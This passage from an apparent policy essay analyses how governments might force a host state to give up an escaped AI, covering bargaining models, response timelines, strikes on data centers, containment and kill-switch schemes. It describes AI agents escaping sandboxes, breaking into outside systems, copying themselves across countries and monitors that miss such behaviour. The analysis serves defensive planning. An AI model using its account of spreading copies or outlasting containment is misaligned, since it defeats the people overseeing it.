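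This is limited evidence of dependence, because the public had been able to use Fable for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic trained a new filter to block Amazon's method, and Fable was available again the next day. The politicians were mostly worried about what Washington might cut off next. Their reaction suggests that a government may resist losing an AI it doesn't yet depend on, because of what it hopes to do with it.

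### What al-Qaeda gave the Taliban

The Taliban also benefited from sheltering Osama bin Laden. The September 11 commission estimated that al-Qaeda paid them up to $20 million a year. Al-Qaeda's Arab fighters joined the Taliban's war against the Northern Alliance, the main armed opposition. Two days before the September 11 attacks, al-Qaeda assassins killed the Alliance's best commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud.

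This help was valuable to a poor government at war, but the Taliban could have managed without it. They took Kabul in September 1996, when bin Laden had been in Afghanistan for only a few months, and Pakistan was a more important backer. In material terms, keeping him did them far more harm than good, because it led to their losing the country in 2001. Their leader, Mullah Omar, justified protecting him by appealing to Islam and to the duty to protect a guest.

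Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, said that Omar agreed in principle in June 1998 to hand over bin Laden, but angrily refused when Turki returned in September. Between the two visits, al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies and the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan. If Turki's account is right, the chance to get bin Laden handed over disappeared in about three months, and the Taliban's need for money had little to do with it.

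An AI could be worth far more to its host than al-Qaeda was to the Taliban. It could work in every ministry at once, and the host might have no ally to rely on as the Taliban relied on Pakistan. Religion and hospitality would give the host little reason to protect an AI, but national pride might give it one, especially if the demand to give up the AI were accompanied by missile strikes.

### When a threat stops working

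In a simple model, a host gives up the AI as long as the host's expected loss from defiance is greater than the AI's value to it. The expected loss is the damage other governments threaten, multiplied by the probability that they will carry out the threat. If the host sees a 50 percent chance of suffering 40 units of damage, its expected loss is 20 units.

Suppose the AI is worth 10 when the crisis begins, and its value grows by 10 percent a week as the host finds more uses for it. After t weeks it is worth

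value = 10 × 1.1^t

If the AI's value to its host starts at 10 and grows 10% a week, it reaches 20, the point at which the threat stops working, in just over seven weeks (ln 2 / ln 1.1). The host therefore gives way to a threat made in week 3, when the AI is worth 13.3, but resists the same threat in week 10, when the AI is worth 25.9.

| Growth in the AI's value per week | Threat of 20 works until | Threat of 40 works until |
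|---|---|---|
| 2% | Week 35 | Week 70 |
| 5% | Week 14.2 | Week 28.4 |
| 10% | Week 7.3 | Week 14.5 |
| 20% | Week 3.8 | Week 7.6 |

The numbers in the table are invented, but they illustrate how much the growth rate matters. If the AI's value grows by 10 percent a week, doubling the threat keeps it effective for only seven more weeks. If the value grows by 2 percent a week, even slow diplomacy has a reasonable chance. Growth of 10 percent a week could not last long, because it would make the AI 142 times as valuable after a year, and a government would run out of profitable uses for it well before then. If the value leveled off at 18, a threat of 20 would never stop working.

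The model assumes a shortsighted host. Leaders who expected the AI to be worth 26 in week 10 would take that into account in week 3 and might refuse from the start. Political scientists have studied this as a problem of shifting power, mainly to explain why states go to war even though fighting is wasteful.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein sets out James Fearon's standard account of why wars happen. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, then fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Both sides would therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4, so war needs a further explanation. One is that the weaker side may later become the stronger one, and it cannot convincingly promise not to demand more when it does. Robert Powell showed that such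 problems can lead to war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

Goldstein applies this to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. People could not trust an AI to keep a bargain if they expected it to become much stronger. A host state would have a similar problem. It might sincerely promise to keep the AI on a few hundred chips and use it only in hospitals. But if the AI later strengthened the host's army and economy, the host could break the promise at less risk. Other governments would foresee this and might prefer to attack early. Expecting that, the host would have a reason to hide the AI before serious negotiations began.

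Fearon also argued that states can often adjust to a gradual shift in power through a series of bargains, while a sudden shift is more dangerous. The smooth 10 percent growth in the example is therefore a fairly hopeful assumption, because foreign governments could respond by improving their offer each week. They would have much less time if the AI suddenly learned to break into military networks.

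One compromise would let the host keep the AI while foreign inspectors held an off switch. Goldstein explains that an AI and humanity would find it hard to agree on such a switch because accepting it would weaken the AI. It would also weaken a host whose army used the AI, since the inspectors could disable part of its defenses. Allied politicians were alarmed when the United States used a switch of this kind on a model they had only just begun to use, and a hostile government would be very unlikely to accept one.

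Even a well-chosen threat could fail if the host and foreign governments disagreed about what the AI was worth. The host would see the AI's work every day, while the governments would have to guess its value. The host could also exaggerate its dependence to make threats look pointless. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common with AI because its abilities are hard to measure.

### Why a host might give the AI up anyway

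The host might fear an AI that had already escaped from one owner. The host's security services would probably wonder whether the AI was spying on them or planning to escape again. This could make the government eager to get rid of it, especially after a serious incident at home. But Goldstein suggests that many people assume AI systems will always be obedient, and that leaders who thought so would blame the escape on the developers and expect to do better themselves.

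A nervous government could instead keep the AI on an isolated network. That would make it harder for the AI to copy itself or gain resources, because it could not easily send its weights abroad or rent chips. Isolation would do much less to prevent the government from becoming dependent on the AI. The Pentagon kept Claude in tightly controlled parts of its classified networks and gave it no direct control over weapons, yet took seven months to remove it.

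Some hosts might want the AI mainly as something to trade. Syria kept Öcalan partly because he was useful in its dispute with Turkey over water. A government with that motive has a reason to limit its dependence on the AI, so that it can still hand it over. It also has a reason to wait, since foreign governments may offer more as they become more afraid of the AI. But the delay could give the AI time to escape from the host as well, leaving the host with nothing to trade.

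Finally, the host might prefer a safer AI that did the same work. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the formal ban on Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the department had invited four leading AI companies to provide models because it needed "more than one option". A host already using several AI systems would lose less by giving one up, and foreign governments could offer it a replacement as part of a deal.

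After June 2026, a host might doubt that an American replacement would stay switched on. An open-weight model running on the host's own chips would be a more credible offer, because nobody could withdraw it. But it would have to be good enough to replace the escaped AI, and governments may be reluctant to give a model that capable to a state they have just been threatening.

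## The two timelines side by side

No past case shows how long a response to a state-sheltered AI would take, because no government is known to have traced one, threatened the state sheltering it and waited for an answer. The nearest substitute is to add up the time each stage took in a case where that stage went quickly.

### A best case of 36 days

OpenAI recognized its own agents on 20 July 2026, 11 days after their first recorded move against Hugging Face. In 1990 the Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait. In 1998 Syria expelled Öcalan about three weeks after a Turkish general demanded it.

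response time = 11 + 4 + 21 = 36 days

No government has ever done all of this in 36 days. The total adds up the fastest stages of three different cases, and each was fast for a reason that might not apply again. OpenAI had the logs, and nobody needed to investigate who had occupied Kuwait. Syria gave way to a threat of invasion. The sanctions that the UN approved so quickly against Iraq failed to get its army out of Kuwait, so the total combines the speed of sanctions with the success of a threat of invasion.

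Other figures from the record change the total considerably.

| Change to the best case | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 36 days |
| Identification takes 2 days, as when OpenAI alerted New South Wales | 27 days |
| Identification takes 54 days, as with the Medicare portal | 79 days |
| Compliance takes 7 days, counting from the Turkish president's written threat | 22 days |
| The host needs 10 more days to find every copy, as OpenAI did | 46 days |

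With both favorable changes, the total is 13 days. Libya took more than ten years, so 36 days is near the fast end of a wide range.

Force can arrive sooner. The United States bombed Libya in 1986 ten days after the Berlin nightclub bombing, and India struck Pakistan 15 days after the Pahalgam attack. Both counts include the time spent deciding whom to blame. A government willing to attack a data center might therefore strike between day 10 and day 15, about three weeks before the host would give in, even in the best case.

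Copying is the only one of the three windows that a 36-day response clearly misses. A host that wants spare copies of the AI can have them in several cities within a day or two. In Palisade's tests, an AI without such help needed about an hour per copy, although the targets were easy. If it could do the same on the open internet, it would have 11 days to spread before anyone knew where it came from. Even a 13-day response would be too late to prevent that.

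The resource window depends on scale. By day 36 an AI could be renting enough chips to keep a few copies running, but xAI needed 122 days to install 100,000 chips, even with every advantage. The timing is closest for the dependence window. Day 36 falls just after week 5 in the invented bargaining example. At week 5, a threat of 20 still works if the AI's value to the host grows by 10 percent a week, but has already failed if it grows by 20 percent. The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that dependence takes months to develop, at least in a large bureaucracy.

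Premise 3 therefore matters a great deal. If missing the copying window makes any later action pointless, coercion is too slow in nearly every case. Otherwise, governments still have time to achieve some of what they might want.

### Three scenarios

How much a missed window matters depends on where the copies are and who controls them. The table puts a strike at day 10 to 15 and compliance at day 36, and it assumes a host that other governments would dare to attack. That almost certainly excludes the United States and China, but not every nuclear power, since India has struck Pakistan.

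| Where the AI is | First window to close | What could arrive in time | What it could still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one large data center, which it needs, with no other copies | Dependence, after weeks or months | A strike, a power cut or the host's compliance | An end to the AI |
| On a few chips, with stored copies at protected sites | Dependence, unless a stored copy leaks abroad first | A chip embargo, strikes on computing sites or the host's compliance | Containment; erasure only if the host gives up every copy |
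| Running in many countries | Copying, probably before anyone identifies the source | Chip controls and shutdowns in countries that cooperate | Fewer and slower replicas, but no assurance of erasure |

The first scenario is the most favorable to coercion. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centers. Foreign governments could also see a large site lose power, which would make it easier to check whether the host had complied.

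But this scenario might fail as soon as the first demand is made. A government that learns its data center is a target has an obvious reason to copy the AI, and five weeks of diplomacy would give it far more time than it needed. A strike without warning avoids this problem but gives up any chance that the host would agree to a shutdown. Some hosts might not copy the AI for fear of losing track of it themselves. Developers could also make copying less useful by building models that run only on particular hardware. Barnett and colleagues list this as a possible safeguard, but rate the technology as not yet having even a working prototype.

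Even if the host had copied the AI, a strike would still keep it from running until the host built another large data center.

In the second scenario, persuasion can reach stored copies that bombing might miss, because the host knows where they are and a foreign air force would have to guess. The shortage of chips keeps the AI small, which gives governments time to offer the host a deal. But the longer they take, the more likely the host is to depend on the AI or lose track of a copy.

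A host could try to protect its chips as well as its stored copies, but that takes much longer. The United Arab Emirates is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI complex because of Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan was for a single campus of ten square miles. The country is now likely to spread the data centers out, and officials are considering putting those that handle military information underground or inside mountains, as NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports. They are also considering missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The information comes from unnamed sources, and the developer says work is progressing as planned. A host that started digging after an AI had escaped would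 not finish within 36 days. It would need to have shelters already or run the AI in buildings that aircraft could hit.

In the third scenario, cutting the response time from 36 days to 18 would leave the AI just as widely distributed, because copies spread within hours or days. To prevent this, governments would have to act within hours or have made it harder for the AI to spread beforehand.

Gruetzemacher suspects that the second scenario is unlikely. If an AI has got beyond one data center, he argues, it has probably spread much further than two or three. That seems plausible for an AI spreading by itself, but a host government could choose to keep only a handful of copies and guard them closely, which would produce the second scenario.

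### What the strikes on Amazon's data centers destroyed

Iran's attacks in the Gulf provide some evidence of what happens when a military hits computing sites. Amazon's cloud division groups its data centers into zones with separate power and cooling, and the system can cope with losing one zone in a region but not two. On 1 March 2026, drones knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and one in Bahrain lost power after a nearby strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large banks in the Emirates reported disruptions.

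The drones put the data centers out of operation without flattening them. ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) quotes Amazon as reporting structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

The effects lasted much longer than the attack. On 15 September, more than six months later, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. The company said it had "exhausted every option" for Bahrain (quoted in Geo News, 2026, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*) and promised its next update there for early 2027.

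Most customers nevertheless kept their data. Within about a day of the first strikes, Amazon had advised them to back it up and move to other regions. In Bahrain, most had moved by the time a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The data that was permanently lost had no copy elsewhere.

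Such an attack could therefore end an AI in the first scenario. In the second, it could take away scarce chips for months but leave the stored copies untouched. In the third, it would remove one location among many. The weeks between the two failures in Bahrain also suggest that hitting a host's data centers gradually, to increase the pressure, could give an AI time to move. Most customers got out in time, even though a bank has to move customer records and working systems without losing payments. An AI would need to move little more than one large file.

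Iran may also have hit a building that did not hold its intended target. Its Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon ran US military work there. Amazon declined to comment. Tom's Hardware cites an Air Force contractor as saying that classified government work stays in facilities in the United States, although other military data may have been affected. A government attacking an AI could make the same mistake, and it might not find out until the AI appeared elsewhere.

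The strikes are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve. Iran was hitting targets all over the Gulf, and nothing suggests it was trying to erase a particular file. A stronger air force could destroy an unprotected site in one night. The attacks also took place during an ongoing war, so we can't infer from them how a host would respond to a strike in peacetime.

### What a host can give up after the AI has spread

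In the third scenario, a host cannot surrender replicas that it doesn't control. Punishing it until it surrenders them would break Schelling's rule that the target must be able to comply, and would probably convince its leaders that cooperation is useless. Other governments would need to ask for something else.

The host could still shut down its own data center, which may be the largest one available to the AI. It could also open its logs, which might show where the AI had sent data, which accounts it had used and which stolen passwords it held. A copy of the weights would let investigators study how the AI behaves and learn what to look for elsewhere. A demand for evidence is still worth making on day 36 or even day 100, although logs get less useful as the AI moves to other machines.

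Countries that did not help shelter the AI would have to do much of the remaining work. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing copies through their internet addresses and making cloud companies, online banks and freelance job sites verify their customers, which would make it harder for an AI to earn money and rent chips. They also suggest telling the public not to help the AI. But they consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that has spread across personal computers.

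As of July 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers, but they considered chips that report their own location and the monitoring of personal computers far from ready. Containment would therefore work best against an AI that needed many specialized chips. The smaller model in Palisade's tests runs on one older chip, and those enforcing an embargo would be unlikely to find every chip of that kind.

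### Costly or impossible

Premise 3 assumes that control can't be regained once the window is missed. Gruetzemacher's framework uses a better distinction from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". For an AI with copies in twenty countries, it might be extremely costly but still possible, as long as the AI relied on data centers, networks and power stations that people could switch off.

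Gruetzemacher divides the measures for containing an AI into three classes by cost:

- Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data center.
- Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centers, cutting network connections and disabling autonomous robots.
- Class 2 shuts down essential infrastructure on a large scale, including power, and would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

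The first scenario calls for Class 0 and the second for Class 0 or 1. The third would start at Class 1, and only an AI that threatened human control altogether could justify Class 2. Recovery becomes impossible when an AI no longer depends on anything people can shut off, or when it can stop them from doing so. Gruetzemacher thinks governments can make that less likely in advance, for instance by giving power stations physical shutdown controls that only a person can operate.

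His categories help separate the cases, but they don't show that containment would succeed. The framework also leaves out geopolitics, except for the point that the response would require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. A state that protects the AI makes both harder. It could keep its power stations and data centers running while everyone else turned theirs off.

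Even so, premise 3 is too strong. It holds in the third scenario if governments want to erase the AI, because no amount of pressure on the host can recover every copy. But if they want to keep the AI from operating on a large scale, they can still make progress after the copying window has closed by denying the copies chips. A few copies might keep running, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm they could do.

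### RAND's three options against a dispersed AI

If even a few replicas of the AI were intolerable, governments might consider measures that reach everywhere at once. Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered only those that the United States might take quickly and alone, against an AI that posed an imminent, catastrophic threat and had spread or was about to spread worldwide.

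A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is the most violent of them. A nuclear weapon explodes in space, and the resulting burst of energy can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

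The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, so large data centers might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks that if the targets are known, cutting the power to a group of data centers would probably be better.

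Shutting down the internet would make it harder for replicas to spread and coordinate. The United States has the most influence over the domain name system, the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the servers at the top of that system, and nine are based in the United States. Without those servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But the directory exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI could store the addresses and use them directly.

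Cutting physical connections would be harder to get around. Disabling important groups of undersea cables and the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, private cables and connections within countries. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find the replicas without using the internet.

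Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as isolating part of a network. Cutting off one host country would be much easier than cutting off the world, especially if the country relied on a few cables. In the first two scenarios, cutting off the country could slow an AI's attempts to send its weights abroad or use rented chips there, although someone could still carry the weights across the border on a drive.

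The third option is to use specialized AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find replicas and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to run on whatever machines it could find. But if its operators restricted the hunter enough to keep control, it might lose to an opponent with no such restrictions. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options, but they remain speculative. They would be unlikely to be ready by day 36 unless someone had built and tested them beforehand.

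Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world. Gruetzemacher, one of the paper's peer reviewers, is slightly more hopeful about networks. He argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, though he expects the AI to keep spreading. These findings count against a quick, worldwide solution but have much less bearing on ordinary containment, which Vermeer did not set out to study.

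### How long containment would have to last

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock". The surviving copies could start running again, possibly with more information about what went wrong the first time. Keeping some restrictions indefinitely would be a sure way to prevent this, and replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be almost as sure. He doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had been close to existential.

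Governments that failed to stop the AI before it copied itself would therefore need patience more than speed. The sanctions on Libya were modest and cost most other countries little, yet support for them was weakening after about five years. Restrictions on chips, cloud computing and network access would cost far more, and companies would press to have them lifted. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to avoid drawing attention to itself, which would make it very tempting to restore normal service. Officials would then have to defend the restrictions without being able to show that any copy of the AI still existed.

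## Responses authorized in advance

Keeping an AI contained for years would be hard, so governments would do better to stop it before it spread. With a preauthorized response, allies and legislatures debate and agree on the conditions and the penalty before any AI escapes, so nobody has to win a vote while one is copying itself.

Authorizing a response in advance would save little time. Authorization takes four days in the 36-day best case, so removing it leaves 32. In the older cases, the gap between the first UN demand and the first UN sanctions was longer, at 30 days for the Taliban, 85 for Libya and 100 for Sudan. But the Libyan case took 3,757 days in all, so saving 85 would have made little difference.

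Saving more time would require hosts to give in sooner. Qaddafi had reason to hold out because the coalition against him was losing members. If the penalty is already law and will take effect unless somebody stops it, a host gains less by waiting for its opponents to disagree. Schelling similarly argued that threats are easier to believe when the side making them has given up some of its freedom to back down.

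Preauthorization could also deter a government that has not yet taken in an AI. A government that knows the penalty beforehand can turn the AI away before its ministries depend on it, which is easier than giving it up later. This works only if the government knows it has the AI and is free to choose.

### The parts of a scheme

Anyone drafting a preauthorized response has to settle six things:

- the trigger, meaning the event that sets off the response
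- the standard of evidence for deciding that the event has happened
- who confirms that the evidence is good enough
- the action this permits
- how long the action lasts
- how to call it off

Suppose the countries that export advanced chips agree to stop selling them to any government that refuses for 72 hours to shut down an escaped AI. A panel of experts would have to confirm by a two-thirds vote that the AI is running in that country. Sales would stop for 90 days, or until inspectors had seen the machines switched off. Governments would then have only the facts left to argue about, but investigators would still have to establish them.

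Authorizing a response in advance does not by itself speed up attribution. Governments can train investigators and arrange to share logs beforehand, which would help with or without an agreed penalty. A strict standard of evidence might even slow attribution, because investigators would have more people to convince.

| Design | Stage it shortens | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
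| Automatic shutdown inside a company | Authorization and enforcement, on the company's own machines | Whether an alarm is false, if staff get a say |
| Sanctions and chip cut-offs with automatic effect | Authorization | Whether the host has met the trigger |
| Delegated cyber operations | Authorization, and enforcement if hackers already have access | Whether to attack, at a lower level of command |
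| Standing authority for force | Authorization | Whether to strike |
| A published threat of sabotage, or a treaty with enforcement powers | Authorization, and compliance if the host believes the threat | Whether to carry it out |

### Shutdown inside a company

In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alarm from a hacking test and advised letting the test continue. Under the plan OpenAI published that August, another AI model reads the text in which agents work through their tasks and flags signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test if nobody answers the page. The company says the monitoring would have alerted its security team more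 than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what had happened.

The new arrangements soon failed. In September a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. It took about two and a half hours for someone to shut it down by hand. OpenAI then paused much of the work on its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

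To make stopping more reliable, OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central service that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing anything. Once a person or the monitoring model cancels a job, the software rejects that job's requests. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects requests from every job (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Stopping a job doesn't depend on the job's own code, which is sensible because an agent might have tampered with that code.

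CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job, and that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many interventions followed false alerts. A monitor can also miss the behavior. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Twenty went undetected all ten times, and only eight were caught every time.

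A host state could run a stolen model on software that never checks with Control Room. Company shutdowns therefore help mainly by preventing escapes, or by catching one while the AI is still on its developer's machines. As part of a settlement, a host could also agree to run its AI under a similar system while the two sides negotiated.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, also committed the company to a longer pause in development if a model's capabilities reached a "Critical" level of risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put an unreleased model called Astra at that level for hacking. The commitment had some effect, but OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether it applied. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI writes that it needs a broader approach than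 the current framework. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, whereas governments may need years to amend a treaty.

### Circuit breakers

American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough, so nobody has to decide whether investors are right to sell. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent, though neither halt applies late in the day. A 20 percent fall at any hour closes the market until the next day.

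Gruetzemacher suggests circuit breakers of this sort for AI at several levels. A single data center might have an automatic kill switch. A country could split its networks into isolated segments or order an emergency halt to large computing jobs, and several countries might agree to do so together. He thinks governments and companies could install many of these now with fairly little political difficulty.

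But Gruetzemacher recommends automatic responses for accidents, such as trading programs or AI agents driving each other into a spiral that nobody intended. Breaking the connection ends that kind of problem. An AI that deliberately resists control will adapt to whatever people do, and against one he prefers a planned series of escalating measures, each of which somebody has to authorize. A state-sheltered AI might well resist in this way, and the government sheltering it would also adapt on its behalf. His advice therefore supports planning the response in advance more than making it automatic.

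People can react to a trigger before it takes effect, as China's stock market crash in January 2016 illustrates. On 4 January the exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Critics blamed investors who rushed to sell as prices neared the limit, for fear of being locked in. A host that knew a chip cut-off would begin after 72 hours might use that time to stockpile hardware and make copies of the AI.

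### Sanctions that take effect automatically

A 1994 American law required the president to impose sanctions on any country, apart from the five recognized nuclear powers, that tested a nuclear weapon. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on the 13th, two days after the first tests. Everybody knew who was responsible because India announced the tests.

The sanctions did not stop Pakistan from testing on 28 May, though it had the same warning as India and had just seen India punished. The certainty of sanctions made the threat believable, but both governments wanted the bomb more than they feared the penalty. The sanctions were also hard to lift, because the law gave the president almost no freedom to waive them. In July Congress had to exempt food exports after American wheat farmers faced losing sales to Pakistan, and in October it gave the president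 temporary power to waive most of the remaining sanctions.

The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran is the closest precedent for an automatic international response. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council wrote the bargain into resolution 2231, along with a procedure for restoring the sanctions if Iran broke its side. Ten years later Britain, France and Germany used it:

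1. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran was failing to meet its commitments in a significant way. This started a 30-day clock.
2. The sanctions would return at the end of the 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could have vetoed that resolution.
3. On 19 September the Council voted on one. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained. It needed nine votes in favor, so nobody had to use a veto.
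4. On 26 September a proposal from Russia and China to delay the sanctions for six months also received only four votes.
5. As 27 September ended, by Greenwich time, the terms of six earlier resolutions came back into force.

One permanent member can normally block sanctions by voting no, but in this case one could have ensured that they returned. Iran's friends on the Council could protect it only by winning over most of the other members as well as Britain and France, which had started the process.

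Thirty days is still slow for stopping an AI. The Council imposed its trade ban on Iraq in four days without special procedures, so snapback is more useful for getting around a veto than for speed. The drafters wanted to leave time for a settlement, and the three European governments did offer to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The waiting period for a sheltered AI would have to be much shorter, leaving less time for such an offer to work.

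The 30 days also exclude the time spent deciding whether to start the procedure. Iran exceeded its limit on enriched uranium in July 2019, more than six years before the notice. For most of that time the Europeans hoped to save the agreement and chose not to use the procedure. Governments could hesitate in the same way to act against a host that seemed close to giving up an AI.

The United States had tried to start the procedure in August 2020, two years after it left the agreement, but almost all the other Council members replied that it no longer had the right. In 2025 Russia and China called the restoration of sanctions legally void and said they would not recognize it. Even an automatic rule depends on other countries' customs officers and banks to apply it. The sanctions also did not settle the dispute with Iran, and five months after they returned, Iran and the United States were at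 war.

### Chips that need permission to run

A ban on chip sales would do more if governments could also disable chips the host had already bought. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating license. Governments could disable these chips without physical access by refusing to renew their licenses.

The speed of this response would depend on how long each license lasted. With 30-day licenses and renewal dates spread evenly over the month, the average chip would keep running for 15 days after renewals stopped, and the last for 30. With daily licenses, every chip would stop within a day. But daily licenses would also let a foreign government switch off a country's hospitals and banks overnight if these relied on the chips. After Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026, many buyers would look for a supplier whose chips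 could not be switched off this way.

The technology is not ready either. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to operators installing controls at a data center, including kill switches for chips, but a host could remove them. They give mechanisms built into the chips their lowest readiness rating. Chips already in use would lack these mechanisms, and the think tank itself says that every country able to make the most advanced chips would have to take part.

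### Delegated authority for cyber operations

A president can let military commanders approve certain cyberattacks without asking permission each time. In 2018 Donald Trump replaced rules that had required many American agencies to agree on an operation, and gave the defense secretary more authority to act alone. Congress also passed a law that year that applies when the president or defense secretary finds that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting a sustained campaign of cyberattacks against the United States. They may then authorize the military's Cyber Command to disrupt the campaign in foreign networks. The law sets several terms of a response in advance, including which countries it covers, what triggers it and who must confirm the trigger.

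Cyber Command used its new freedom within months. American officials told *The Washington Post* that on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, the command cut the internet connection of a Russian company known for spreading political disinformation. That suggests a similar operation could interrupt an AI for a day or two while other measures get under way.

Even with advance permission, hackers often need months to find a way into a network, so they would have to prepare in countries that might never shelter an AI. They could lose access whenever someone repaired the flaw they were using, and an AI that was good at finding flaws could repair it for its host within days. The AI might also be running on rented chips in a friendly country, where an attack would damage an innocent company's machines. Asking the company to shut the AI down would probably be faster.

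### Standing authority for force

The United States already has a law about states that shelter its enemies. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush signed an authorization to use force against those responsible and anyone who had "harbored" them. The authorization has no expiry date, and later presidents have used it to justify operations in several countries, including against the Islamic State, a group that had broken with al-Qaeda and did not exist under that name in 2001.

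A similar law about AI would not save much time, even if it spared a president a debate in Congress, because American presidents have often used limited force without one. It might have a greater effect on the host, which could no longer count on a divided Congress to prevent an attack. The 2001 law also shows why duration matters. Legislators who wrote "an AI outside its developers' control" into a law in 2026 could not know what a president might use those words to justify in 2046. An expiry date of a year or two would force Congress to update the trigger as AI changed.

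### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed the best-known doctrine of threatened force against AI. They argue that if one superpower tries to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they would otherwise face either a dominant opponent or an AI that nobody controlled. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and say that it already exists between the leading AI powers.

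Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that starts with spying on developers. Governments then move to covert sabotage, for instance by spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, followed by physical attacks on them. At the top, governments attack many data centers at once or threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the ladder beforehand so that it doesn't mistake a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a wider war. They also propose building large data centers far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

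MAIM describes the permitted actions in detail but is vague about most other parts of a preauthorized response. A state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so each government judges for itself whether the trigger has been met. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining escalation thresholds is a problem no purely technical fix will solve.

Some of this would carry over to a state-sheltered AI. An AI that one country has lost control of is among the dangers MAIM is supposed to prevent, and the ladder has several steps between sanctions and bombing. If governments published the ladder, a potential host would have some idea of what to expect.

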